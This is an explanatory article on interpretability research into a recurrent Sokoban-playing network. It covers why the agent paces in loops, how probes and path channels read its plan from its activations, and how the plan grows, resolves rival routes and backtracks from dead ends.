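# What Happens to a Recurrent Agent's Plan While It Paces

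## What is pacing, and what might explain it?

Some neural networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, move their character in a small circle before it touches a box. Researchers call this pacing. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) tested an agent (the character, together with the network that steers it) on a simple level they had drawn, with a single box next to its target and two equally good paths. The agent walked three squares to the right, returned to its starting square, and then took the left path to the box. On an ordinary level with four boxes, it went down, up, down, up and down again between the same few squares before it pushed anything, then solved the puzzle.

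*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a post for a wider audience, compares the agent to people who walk up and down when deep in thought, and describes it as moving around as if "buying time". The comparison implies a testable claim, that the network needs more processing before it can act well and gets it by pacing. Researchers can now read part of the network's plan from its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), so they can check what happens to the plan while the agent paces.

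### The game and the price of a loop

A Sokoban board is a grid of floor squares and walls, and the player has to get a box onto every target square. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. When it steps into a square that holds a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless something blocks it. The agent can push boxes but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there for good, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the level ends. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give these irreversible mistakes as one reason the game is difficult and is so often used to study planning. They also cite a proof that the game is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer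 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained their network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels, earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points.

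On this scale, the six-step detour on the hand-drawn level loses the agent 0.6 points in step penalties. It also reduces the value of every later reward by about 17%, because training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83). Training ought therefore to discourage a loop before a solution that the network would have found anyway. But a loop can be worthwhile if it turns a failure into a solution. An agent that fails a level misses the 10 points and the reward for at least one box, and it keeps incurring the step penalty until the time limit, which was between 91 and 120 steps in training.

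### The network

The network's design comes from DeepMind. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced it under the name DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (the FAR.AI researchers write "Repeating"), and they also discovered that waiting helps it: after up to ten forced idle steps at the start of a level, it went on to solve more of the harder levels. "Model-free" in their title means that nobody gave the network a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Whatever planning it does, it acquired from reward alone. (Their own description of the game puts the step cost at 0.01, a tenth of the figure in the FAR.AI replication, so loops may have been cheaper for the original network.)

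A DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs the whole stack N times for every move. Most of the work on pacing concerns DRC(3,3), which has about 1.29 million parameters in the FAR.AI version. Each move begins with an observation, a small picture of the board with one pixel per square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture into a grid of numbers with the same layout as the board. The grid then goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it can write to, keep or erase. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid, here with 32 numbers (channels) per square, and the update at each square draws mainly on the squares around it. One pass through the three layers is called a tick. At the next tick, the third layer's output feeds back into the first layer. After three ticks, a small output module computes a probability for each of the four directions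 from the result and estimates the reward still to come.

Guez and colleagues write the recurrence compactly. Let $s_{t-1}$ be the contents of the memory after the previous move, $i_t$ the encoded observation, and $f$ one tick. For three ticks per move,

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The memory $s_t$ carries over to the next move, so the network can continue its computation even when the board doesn't change. If $i_{t+1} = i_t$, the network still applies $f$ three more times, starting from where it left off. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) counts this as nine layers of sequential computation per move, three layers times three ticks. Six moves of walking around give the network 54 more layers of computation before it commits to a push.

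A network without such a memory would gain nothing from pacing. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network that computes everything afresh from each observation, and they note that it cannot pace in this sense. If the ResNet always made its most probable move, then on returning to its starting square it would receive the same observation, compute the same output and repeat the loop forever. DRC(3,3) does leave its loops. If it also always makes its most probable move, something in its memory must have changed between its first and second visits to the square. What changed is an open question.

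Walking in a circle differs a little from standing still because the agent's position in the picture changes with every step, but the walls, boxes and targets stay put, so most of the problem is unchanged. The game that DRC(3,3) learned has four movement actions and no action for waiting, so an agent on open floor can pass time only by moving.

### The levels

The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released to other researchers. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and a wall around the edge, which leaves 8 × 8 squares for play. The collection has three difficulty sets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues took a small network, DRC(1,1), wiped its memory at every step, and kept only newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.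 For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%, then collected 3,332 levels that it failed ten times.

The medium set consists of levels that a small network failed to solve when it had no way to carry computation over from one move to the next. If carried-over computation helps anywhere in Sokoban, it should help on these levels. The FAR.AI researchers counted the agent's loops on medium levels, so the rates of pacing they found may not hold for Sokoban in general. After two billion steps of training on unfiltered levels, the DRC(3,3) of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of the medium validation levels and 42.8% of the hard ones.

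### Cycles, thinking steps and pacing

In a *thinking step*, experimenters show the network the same observation again, let its memory update, and discard the move it chooses, so the board doesn't change. A *cycle* is a sequence of the agent's own environment steps (moves in the game) that begins and ends in the same game state, with the agent and every box back where they started. *Pacing* is when the agent walks in a cycle without touching a box.

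Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report an odd failure that shows the difference between a cycle and pacing. On one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. The game may well keep returning to earlier states, but the agent is moving boxes the whole time, and giving it more time doesn't end the loop.

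To see how common cycles are, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran DRC(3,3) on the medium validation levels and recorded every cycle. After merging cycles that went over the same states, they had 13,702. The set has 50,000 levels, so if the run covered all of them, there was about one cycle for every three or four levels. Some levels probably had several cycles, so the share of levels with any cycle is probably lower.

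Most of the cycles began within the first five steps of an episode (one attempt at a level), though some began later. The count covers all cycles, including any in which the agent moved a box and then put it back. A cycle of that kind takes at least ten moves, even on open floor, because after pushing the box the agent has to walk round it, push it back and walk round it again to where it started. Any cycle of fewer than ten moves therefore consists only of walking.

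### Three accounts

On the *computation account*, which the FAR.AI researchers favour, the agent paces because this gives the network time to process. When the plan is poor or unfinished, the network uses the loop's extra ticks to build or repair it before the agent acts on it. Training could have produced this habit unprompted, since loops that led to solved levels would have gained more reward than they lost. Forced waiting helps less on medium levels late in training than it did earlier, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the network has by then learned to pace when a level requires it. Their four-box example fits the account. Given six thinking steps at the start, the agent skipped the wandering, went straight to the first box and played the same solution as before. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network "seeks test-time compute when needed",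 where test-time compute is the processing a trained network does while in use.

This account claims that the plan improves during the loop and that this improvement is why the loop occurs. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network is using more computation "deliberately", though the word is best not taken literally. They trained a probe, a simple linear model, to tell from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle at that moment. The probe's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 100%, was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a rule that always answers "yes". They concluded that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. This is compatible with the computation account, since a habit can serve a purpose without any internal record of the habit, but it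 makes it unlikely that the network knows it is stalling.

The *indecision account* starts from the hand-drawn level, where the two paths were equally good, so the six moves cannot have led the agent to a better one. A more natural reading is that the network held two plans at once and the agent followed whichever was stronger at the moment, first the one on the right and then the one on the left. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the network's internals and found that when a box has two equally good routes to a target, both appear in the activations at first. Connections between the rival directions then suppress the weaker route until only one remains, which they call a winner-takes-all mechanism. In their example, this happened within a couple of moves. But the agent has to move on every step, even while both plans are active, and it will turn round if the other plan becomes stronger.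 On this account, the agent loops because control alternates between rival plans, and its plan may or may not be better afterwards.

On the *by-product account*, the most deflationary, pacing has some other cause, and the plan changes during it only as it would on any other step. Training included a small bonus for keeping the choice of moves somewhat random, which could leave the agent taking some pointless steps. Or the network may handle some positions badly. This account could also explain why cycles bunch at the start of an episode. A push usually takes many moves to undo, if the agent can undo it at all, so most cycles have to happen while the agent is walking without pushing, and episodes normally open with a stretch of such walking. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues accept that a minority of cycles are accidental, and they suspect that the weaker DRC(1,1) makes comparatively more of them.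 The by-product account extends this explanation to pacing in general.

Watching the agent move is not enough to choose among these accounts, because all of them are consistent with loops near the start of a level. They are also all consistent with the main behavioural evidence for the computation account, which is that thinking steps remove most of the early cycles. The thinking steps could give the network time to build a plan, or let it settle on one of two competing plans before the agent has to move. Or the network's first few outputs on a new level may be unreliable for some reason unrelated to planning, in which case thinking steps help because the experimenters discard those outputs.

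Success after a loop also doesn't show why the agent paced. The agent solves most medium levels anyway, and when it paces and then succeeds, we can't tell whether it would have succeeded without pacing. More than one account could also be true. A network that wavers between two plans might improve both while it does so, and the cause of pacing could differ between levels. Bush and colleagues raise the same difficulty about planning in general. Behaviour that looks like planning, including better play with more time, might come from some other mechanism, so they examined the network's internal representations.

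## How can the network's plan be read from its activations?

A researcher can read a plan out of a DRC network either by training a probe to predict a future move from the activations at a square, or by looking directly at single channels whose activity already represents one. Both methods rely on the match between the network's grids and the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store what it had computed about a square at that square's position in the grid. If so, a researcher can read the plan one square at a time and then assemble it.

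### Labels from the agent's own future

A probe learns from examples with correct answers, which here come from the agent's later moves. The researchers let the agent finish an episode, then go back to each earlier moment and label every square with what happened there afterwards. The most important label is the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off the square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no box leaves it again.

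Take a board of three rows (a to c) and four columns. A box stands on b2, the target is c4, and the agent is on b1. The agent pushes the box right twice, which brings it to b4, then walks round by a3 to a4 and pushes it down onto the target. Before the first move, the labels are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | never | never | never | never |
| **b** | never | right | right | down |
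| **c** | never | never | never | never |

Only b2 and b3 of the twelve squares have the label "right", meaning that the next push off the square is to the right. After the first push, the label of b2 changes to "never", because no box will leave it again. The target square c4 has the label "never" from the start, since the box stays there. The label records only the next push. If a second box were later pushed down through b3, b3 would keep the label "right" until the first box had left it, then change to "down".

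A second set of labels describes the agent's own movements. Bush and colleagues label each square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The FAR.AI researchers label each square with the direction in which the agent will next step off it.

### What the probes take in

For each possible label $k$, a linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$, one for every activation it takes in. If $g$ is the list of activations at a square, the probe computes a score (a logit)

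$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. It uses the same weights at every square of the board.

Each probe used by Bush and colleagues takes as input the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state (the LSTM's memory) at a single square after the last tick of a move. With five labels, a probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few for it to learn much about Sokoban by itself. The researchers trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as the FAR.AI network. They fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

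Even a small probe might succeed just because the network passes the picture of the board on to its layers, and part of the answer can be predicted from the picture alone. For example, no box ever leaves a wall square. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw observation. The probes on the cell state did far better, so the network must have computed something about future moves that a linear model can't get from the picture. They also tried probes that take in a 3 × 3 patch of squares. This helped the baseline a great deal but the cell-state probes hardly at all, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square. The cell-state probes scored similarly at all three layers.

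Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied the same method to the FAR.AI network, whose pacing the researchers had counted. Their probes take in more numbers per square, 192 in total, with 32 from the cell state and 32 from the hidden state (the output that a layer computes from its cell state and passes on) in each of the three layers. During training, a penalty on large weights pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. The examples came from hard levels and excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

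### How well they predict

On the small board above, nine of the twelve squares have the label "never". A probe that answered "never" everywhere would be right 75% of the time and would contain no plan at all. For this reason both groups report F1 scores. For a single label such as "right", precision $P$ is the share of the squares marked "right" by the probe that really have that label, recall $R$ is the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds, and

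$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the probe marked b2 and missed b3, its precision would be 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 score 67%.

The F1 scores from Bush and colleagues and from Taufeeque and colleagues are not comparable, because the two groups combine the labels differently. Bush and colleagues average the F1 scores of the five labels, so each rare direction counts as much as the common "never". Taufeeque and colleagues pool the decisions for all labels into one count. If that pool included "never", the score would equal plain accuracy, because every wrong label would count once as a false alarm and once as a miss. They probably leave "never" out, because probes on single layers of the FAR.AI ResNet, apparently scored the same way, reached only 63.9%. Labeling every square "never" would give a higher accuracy than that on boards where most squares have no push.

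The probe for box pushes, which the FAR.AI researchers call Box-Directions, has an F1 score of 86.4%. Agent-Directions, the probe for the agent's walking, has an F1 score of 72.3%. Box-Directions also identifies at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happen, which is more steps than it takes to solve a typical training level. The 90% figure is a kind of recall, so it doesn't account for pushes that the probe predicted but the agent never made.

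Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a map of box pushes is an incomplete plan, since it leaves out the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes and its walk to the next one. They trained more probes to read some of this missing information. The probe for the next box scored 74.2%, and the probe for the next target only 54.3%. They still treat the box pushes as the plan proper, because these hold most of the information needed to solve a level. This choice matters for studying pacing because the box map describes what the agent will do after the loop, not the loop itself.

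### Path channels

The same paper hinted that a probe might be unnecessary. Four channels in the last layer track the agent's next move, one for each direction. The channel for "right" alone had an F1 score of 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for a probe that could also use the other channels.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues went through all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand (three layers of 32) and sorted them by what their activity marks:

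| Group | What activity marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | a future push off the square, in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | a future step of the agent off the square, in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | the agent's very next move | 4 |
| Next action, across the board | the same move, copied to every square | 4 |
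| Entities | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | nothing the researchers could make out | 21 |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the top three rows *path channels*. Strong activation at b2 in a box-right channel means that if a box is on b2, the agent will push it right. Reading the channels this way doesn't require training a model, but it does require some calibration. In some channels, a strongly negative value marks the move. Many of the grids are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to estimate each shift to align the two.

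The researchers checked their sorting by trying to reconstruct each channel's activity from features of the level. For box channels, the correlation averaged 66.4% when the features included the agent's future moves and 20.8% when they included only what is visible on the board. Unlabeled channels scored about 40% and 16% on the same test, so they also hold some information about future moves, and the border between path channels and the rest is less sharp than it looks in the table.

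Path channels also differ in how far ahead they predict moves. Short-term channels predict well up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels predict best from about 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box channels in the researchers' catalogue are long-term. Having both kinds lets the network plan two pushes off the same square. When a second box will later cross b3 on its way down, a short-term channel holds "right" for the first box while a long-term channel holds "down" for the second. Once the first box has gone, the short-term "down" channel becomes active at b3. A probe trained on the next push would output only "right" until then.

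This could all have been a quirk of one trained network. The researchers therefore wrote an automatic version of the sorting and ran it on four more DRC(3,3) networks that had started from different random weights. It found both short-term and long-term channels in each, and between 21 and 28 box channels. (The automatic labels are rougher than the manual ones: where the researchers could compare the two, the F1 score for path channels was 73.7%.)

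### Does the agent follow the plan?

A channel could predict future pushes accurately even if nothing later in the computation depended on it, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses what the probe has found. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the readout gives a different move, then check whether the agent makes that move.

Bush and colleagues do this by adding the probe's weights for the desired label to the activations at the square. That raises the label's score by a fixed amount, however high or low it was before. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a more exact edit, which brings the score up to a set value $\alpha$ and disturbs the activations as little as possible. Let $h$ be the activations and $p$ the probe's weights for one direction. They look for the $h'$ closest to $h$ whose score $p \cdot h'$ is at least $\alpha$. Any change at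 right angles to $p$ would leave the score where it was, so the shortest route to a higher score runs along $p$ itself. This gives

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

With two activations, $h = (2, 1)$, weights $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 30$, the score starts at 10 and $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is 25. The edit adds 20/25 of $p$, which gives $h' = (4.4,\ 4.2)$ and raises the score to 30. If the score is already 30 or more, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores of the other labels to zero. They report that on standard hard levels they needed this method to see any effect.

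The researchers had to choose $\alpha$ carefully, because a low value may not change the move and a high one can make the agent act at random. At the best setting, an edit with the Box-Directions probe redirected the box in 49.3% of cases. They suggest that many of the failures happened because the new direction would have run the box into an obvious dead end, such as a wall from which the agent would later have to retrieve it. They therefore added a "best-case" score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. The Box-Directions probe scored 82.5% on this measure.

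That increase is weaker support for the dead-end explanation than it seems. Three attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time, independently of one another, would produce at least one success in 87% of cases (1 − 0.507³ ≈ 0.87), with no dead ends in the story. The best-case score is still the one to use for comparison with the path channels, because Taufeeque and colleagues scored their channel edits in the same way:

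| What the researchers edited | Average over directions | Any of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Box-Directions probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent-Directions probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box-movement channels | – | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | – | 53.2% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | – | 88.1% |

For box pushes, the channels have only a small advantage over the probe, and the error margins (about two percentage points either way) overlap. The difference is large for the agent's walking. The agent channels still do much worse than the box channels. The researchers explain that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test didn't filter for this. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but this result is less informative about planning because the network's output module takes the move more or less directly from those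 channels.

In most of these tests the edit lasts for one move. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps on a nearly empty level and then stopped, the agent dropped the route and took a shorter one. They suspect this happens because they edited only the square where the box stood, and the rest of the old plan remained in the activations around it.

Bush and colleagues tested whether an edit can change a whole route. They made 400 levels, 200 for walking and 200 for pushing a box, each with a short route and a long route to the same end. By default, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. A trial succeeded only if the agent then solved the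 level by the long route.

In the walking levels, this worked in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of trials for edits to the first, second and third layer. In the box levels, it worked in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%. As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. These succeeded in about 30% of trials in most conditions, though the rate varied widely between sets of random vectors. A random disturbance can evidently be enough to send the agent the other way round. The first-layer box result is therefore modest, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random vectors. In the third layer, random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of the box trials, so the 80.6% is hard to attribute to disturbance.

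Another of their experiments bears more directly on pacing. They drew 200 levels in which the obvious first push, onto a target next to the box, blocks the only corridor to another box. The agent solves none of these levels without thinking steps, but most of them with a few. Bush and colleagues then gave the agent no thinking steps and instead wrote a piece of the right plan into its activations, either that the agent will step onto the corridor's entrance or that it will push the first box out of the way. With suitable settings, this let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Which piece worked depended on the layer. In the second layer, the step into the corridor was highly effective, while the box move did no better than random vectors. So, at least on these levels, a correct entry in the plan can replace extra processing time, as one would expect if the extra time normally serves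 to produce that entry.

### What the network carries from one move to the next

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels carry information from one move to the next, because pacing could help only through such information. At each step, they set the previous values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the observation and the other channels. A channel reset this way can still help compute the current move, but it can't store anything from earlier moves.

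The treatment lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6% when applied to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also treated a random 37 of the path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as treating the 37 other channels. Most of the useful information the network carries between moves is therefore in the channels that hold the plan. The 10.5% drop is still a real loss, and it fits the finding that unlabelled channels also correlate with future moves.

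Replacing the FAR.AI network's cell state with its average value at the start of every step reduced performance by 21.3%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve anything. Bush and colleagues probe the cell state, which seems to be the less important store in the FAR.AI network. But the two states look very similar in that network, so a probe on either should find much the same plan.

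### What a high score means

Path channels help to explain why a probe that predicts the plan well can be poor at steering it. Training puts weight on any channel that improves the probe's predictions, including channels that merely vary along with the plan. When researchers edit the activations along the probe's weights, part of the change goes into channels that have no influence on the move. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is why probe edits succeed less often than channel edits. For the agent's walking, the gap between success rates of 20.7% and 53.2% suggests that the problem is serious. It seems minor for box pushes, which matters because the measurements of the plan during pacing rely on the box probe.

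A probe outputs one label per square, so if the network holds two rival plans for the same box, the probe's map shows only the one with the higher score at that moment. The path channels have a separate value for each direction, so both plans can be visible at once. Testing the indecision account therefore requires the channels, or at least the probe's underlying scores.

Another weakness of the F1 score is that its labels record what the agent later did, whether or not it was sensible. On the level where the agent endlessly swaps two boxes, a readout that predicted every push would score 100%, although the agent fails. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on the ResNet that scored 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), although the ResNet solves only 59.4% of medium levels and DRC(3,3) solves 76.6%. The two probes were tested on different levels, so the comparison is rough, but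 it suggests that the ResNet's future moves are about as easy to read from its activations as DRC(3,3)'s, even though they are worse.

A low F1 score can make a plan look worse than it is. Suppose a box has two equally good routes to its target, and the network first plans to use the left one, then switches to the right one. The early plan counts as wrong because the labels record the route the agent took. The F1 score rises when the network switches, even though the new plan is no better. A rising F1 score shows that the readout is getting closer to what the agent will do. The network may have found a better plan, or it may have settled on one of two equally good ones.

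## How does the plan grow and change from one step to the next?

In DRC(3,3), the plan for a box grows from both ends. Short pieces of path appear at the boxes and the targets, lengthen square by square and join. If a piece runs into a wall, the network can erase it and try another route. Taufeeque and colleagues had already reported from probes that the plan becomes longer and better over the first steps of a level. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of the path-channel paper, traced this growth to particular weights in the network. That explanation lets us work out how a few more ticks change a plan when the boxes stay where they are.

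### One tick in equations

In the equations below, $c$ is a layer's cell state and $h$ its hidden state. At tick $n$, layer $d$ computes four more grids, the gates $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. All four draw on the same inputs. For each gate $g$, the layer first adds up

$$z_g = W_{ge} * e_t + W_{g1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{g2} * h_{d}^{n-1} + b_g.$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at step $t$, $h_{d-1}^{n}$ is what the layer below has just computed, and $h_{d}^{n-1}$ is the layer's own output from the previous tick. (For the first layer, the third layer's output from the previous tick takes the place of $h_{d-1}^{n}$.) The $W$s are learned weights and $b_g$ is a learned constant. The star stands for convolution, which makes the value at each square a weighted sum of the inputs on the 3 × 3 patch around it. The layer then computes

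$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o),$$

$$c_d^{n} = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j,$$

$$h_d^{n} = o \odot \tanh(c_d^{n}).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two grids entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. So $f$ determines how much of the old cell state survives, $i$ is a candidate for new content, $j$ determines how much of that candidate gets in, and $o$ determines the size and sign of the output. (The equations leave out two smaller inputs, a summary of the activations over the whole board and a marker for its edge.)

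In a standard LSTM, $o$ lies between 0 and 1, but in this network it can also be negative, which lets a layer turn a positive cell state into a negative output. Suppose the old cell state contributes nothing, $i = 0.8$ and $j = 0.9$. Then $c = 0.72$ and $\tanh(c) \approx 0.62$. With $o = 0.7$ the output is about 0.43, and with $o = -0.7$ it is about −0.43. The network uses such negative values to erase failed paths.

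The terms differ greatly in importance. Averaging out the old cell state costs the network 21% of its performance, as mentioned earlier, and averaging out the hidden state costs it everything. When the researchers treated the gates in the same way, the loss was only 2.7% for $f$ but total for $i$, $j$ or $o$. They therefore simplify the update to

$$h_d^{n} \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j),$$

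where $\mu$ is a constant. The simplification is rough, since 21% is a real loss, and the test left the cell state free to carry information from one tick to the next within a step. But it shows where most of the information from earlier ticks comes in, which is through the hidden states inside $z_g$.

The network mostly maintains its plan by recomputing it at every tick, rather than storing it until it's needed. It computes each square's activation from the activations around it, and a path persists only if this keeps reproducing it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the strength of a plan as the result of an equilibrium. If so, an extra tick can change a plan a lot before it settles but does little afterwards.

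### How a path starts, grows and stops

The encoder starts the paths. Its two layers are linear, so the researchers could combine their weights with each gate's into a single 9 × 9 kernel (a block of convolution weights) that maps the picture directly to the gate. A kernel of that size reaches four squares in every direction. In a box-path channel for one direction, it activates squares that lie in that direction from a box, and squares that lie in the opposite direction from a target.

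On the small board from the previous section, with a box on b2 and a target on c4, the box-right channels would activate on b2 and the squares to its right, where a push to the right would take the box. The box-down channels would activate on a4 and b4, above the target, because a box pushed down from there would arrive at c4. These pieces can be several squares long at the first tick.

*Plan extension kernels* in the recurrent weights then lengthen the pieces. Linear extension kernels carry an activation one square further in the same channel. When b2 is active for "right", a forward kernel activates b3 for "right", and the next convolution can activate b4. Backward kernels extend the path in the opposite direction, starting from the target. Turn extension kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. A box pushed right off b3 lands on b4, so "right" at b3 can activate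 "down" at b4, where the path meets the piece that has grown back from the target. The researchers call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a box ends up after each push.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path tends to continue straight, and turns become important where it can't. This description is somewhat idealised, because the researchers found the pattern by averaging over many kernels. They note that most of the individual kernels for downward pushes don't show it.

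The kernels would extend a path through any square if negative signals did not stop them. In one example, the researchers convolved a finished box-right path with its own extension kernels and found that activation spread onto the squares of the box and the target. Negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancelled this extra activation. Similar negative signals also stop paths at walls.

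A convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel can move information by only one square, but the network performs nine layers of them per move. It also has path channels for the same direction in more than one layer, so a path can advance each time the computation passes through a layer. On a 20 × 20 board, activation had spread 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target by step 1, tick 0. (Steps and ticks both count from zero, so this is the fourth tick. The paper's text says "four steps", but the picture it refers to shows the fourth tick.)

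At that speed, the length of a route should rarely be enough to delay the network on the 8 × 8 playing area of an ordinary level. Two pieces of the plan growing towards each other could cover a route of 14 to 20 squares before the second move. If DRC(3,3) needs more time than that, the cause is more likely to be a choice between routes or a failed path than the route's length.

### Two equal routes

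The researchers drew a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Neither route is shorter. The activations developed as follows:

| Time | Activations in the box-path channels |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Both routes are visible; "down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box |
| Step 0, tick 2 | The competition continues; the network outputs its first move |
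| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" has won at the box; the network outputs its second move |
| Step 2, tick 1 | The extension of the paths is complete |

The winner-takes-all mechanism makes the choice. At each square, the short-term path channels for different directions inhibit one another. The kernels subtract each direction's activation from the others, and the gate's $\sigma$ function exaggerates whatever difference remains. A toy version with invented numbers shows how quickly this works. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations for "down" and "right", and update both with

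$$d' = \sigma(10(d - r)), \qquad r' = \sigma(10(r - d)).$$

| Update | "Down" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A direction that leads by 0.02 dominates almost completely after three updates. If the two directions were exactly tied, the toy version would keep both at 0.5 forever. The real network doesn't get stuck this way because each direction also reinforces itself, and "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does.

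To test whether the inhibition causes the choice, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, so the plan settles because of these connections, not merely because time passes.

The network output its first move on this level while the two routes were still competing. The map of box pushes was incomplete at that point because it contained two good plans but no decision between them. More ticks then produced a decision but not a better route.

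Long-term channels take no part in this competition, which is why they can keep a later push at the same square.

### A dead end

Backtracking is easiest to see on a 20 × 20 level with a misleading corridor. The output module of DRC(3,3) only fits boards of the size it was trained on, so the researchers used a small probe on the last layer to choose moves. The probe is an imperfect substitute, at 77.9% accuracy, but the recurrent layers that form the plan are unchanged.

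By step 1, tick 0, paths are growing forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The backward path reaches a junction, D1, where it can continue up the board or turn left. Because it grows backwards, continuing up adds "down" pushes and turning left adds "right" pushes. Continuing up keeps the path straight, so the stronger linear kernels give "down" a large lead at D1, and the winner-takes-all mechanism suppresses "right".

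This is the wrong choice. The path climbs until it meets a wall at D2, turns along a box-right channel in the third layer, and meets another wall at D3. At step 5, tick 1, the $o$ gate of that channel is strongly negative on the wall squares around D3. The channel's output becomes negative there, as in the numerical example above.

The extension kernels now carry this negative value as they do positive ones. The path grew backwards from D2 to D3, so the box would travel it from D3 to D2, and the forward kernels pass the negative value in that direction. The path weakens square by square until "down" at D1 is weak enough for "right" to become active. The backward path then takes the other branch and joins the path coming from the box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "a form of backtracking", since the network removes the last part of a plan and an alternative emerges.

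The correct plan is in place at what the paper labels "T28". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides, label the same picture step 9, tick 1. Counted from zero that is tick 28 (9 × 3 + 1), so the label appears to refer to ticks and not to moves:

| Time | Tick, counted from zero | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, tick 0 | 3 | Paths are growing from the box and the target |
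| Step 5, tick 1 | 16 | The backward path has reached the wall at D3 |
| Step 9, tick 1 | 28 | The correct path connects the box and the target |

The network took 12 ticks, the processing time of four moves, to get from the dead end to the correct plan. A repair might take less time on a normal-sized board, where distances are shorter. The example shows that the network can replace a bad plan with a good one in four moves, about the length of a small loop.

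To test whether the negative values cause the backtracking, the researchers replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The network no longer backtracked, and its activations continued to the right, through the wall.

They then repeated the test on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half within one step, after a neighbouring square's activation had been negative in the same path channel. At those moments, they forced the neighbour's activation to be positive and counted a success if the planned square's activation kept its strength. The success rate was 85.1% (± 5.0 percentage points) in long-term channels and 48.9% (± 3.3 points) in short-term ones.

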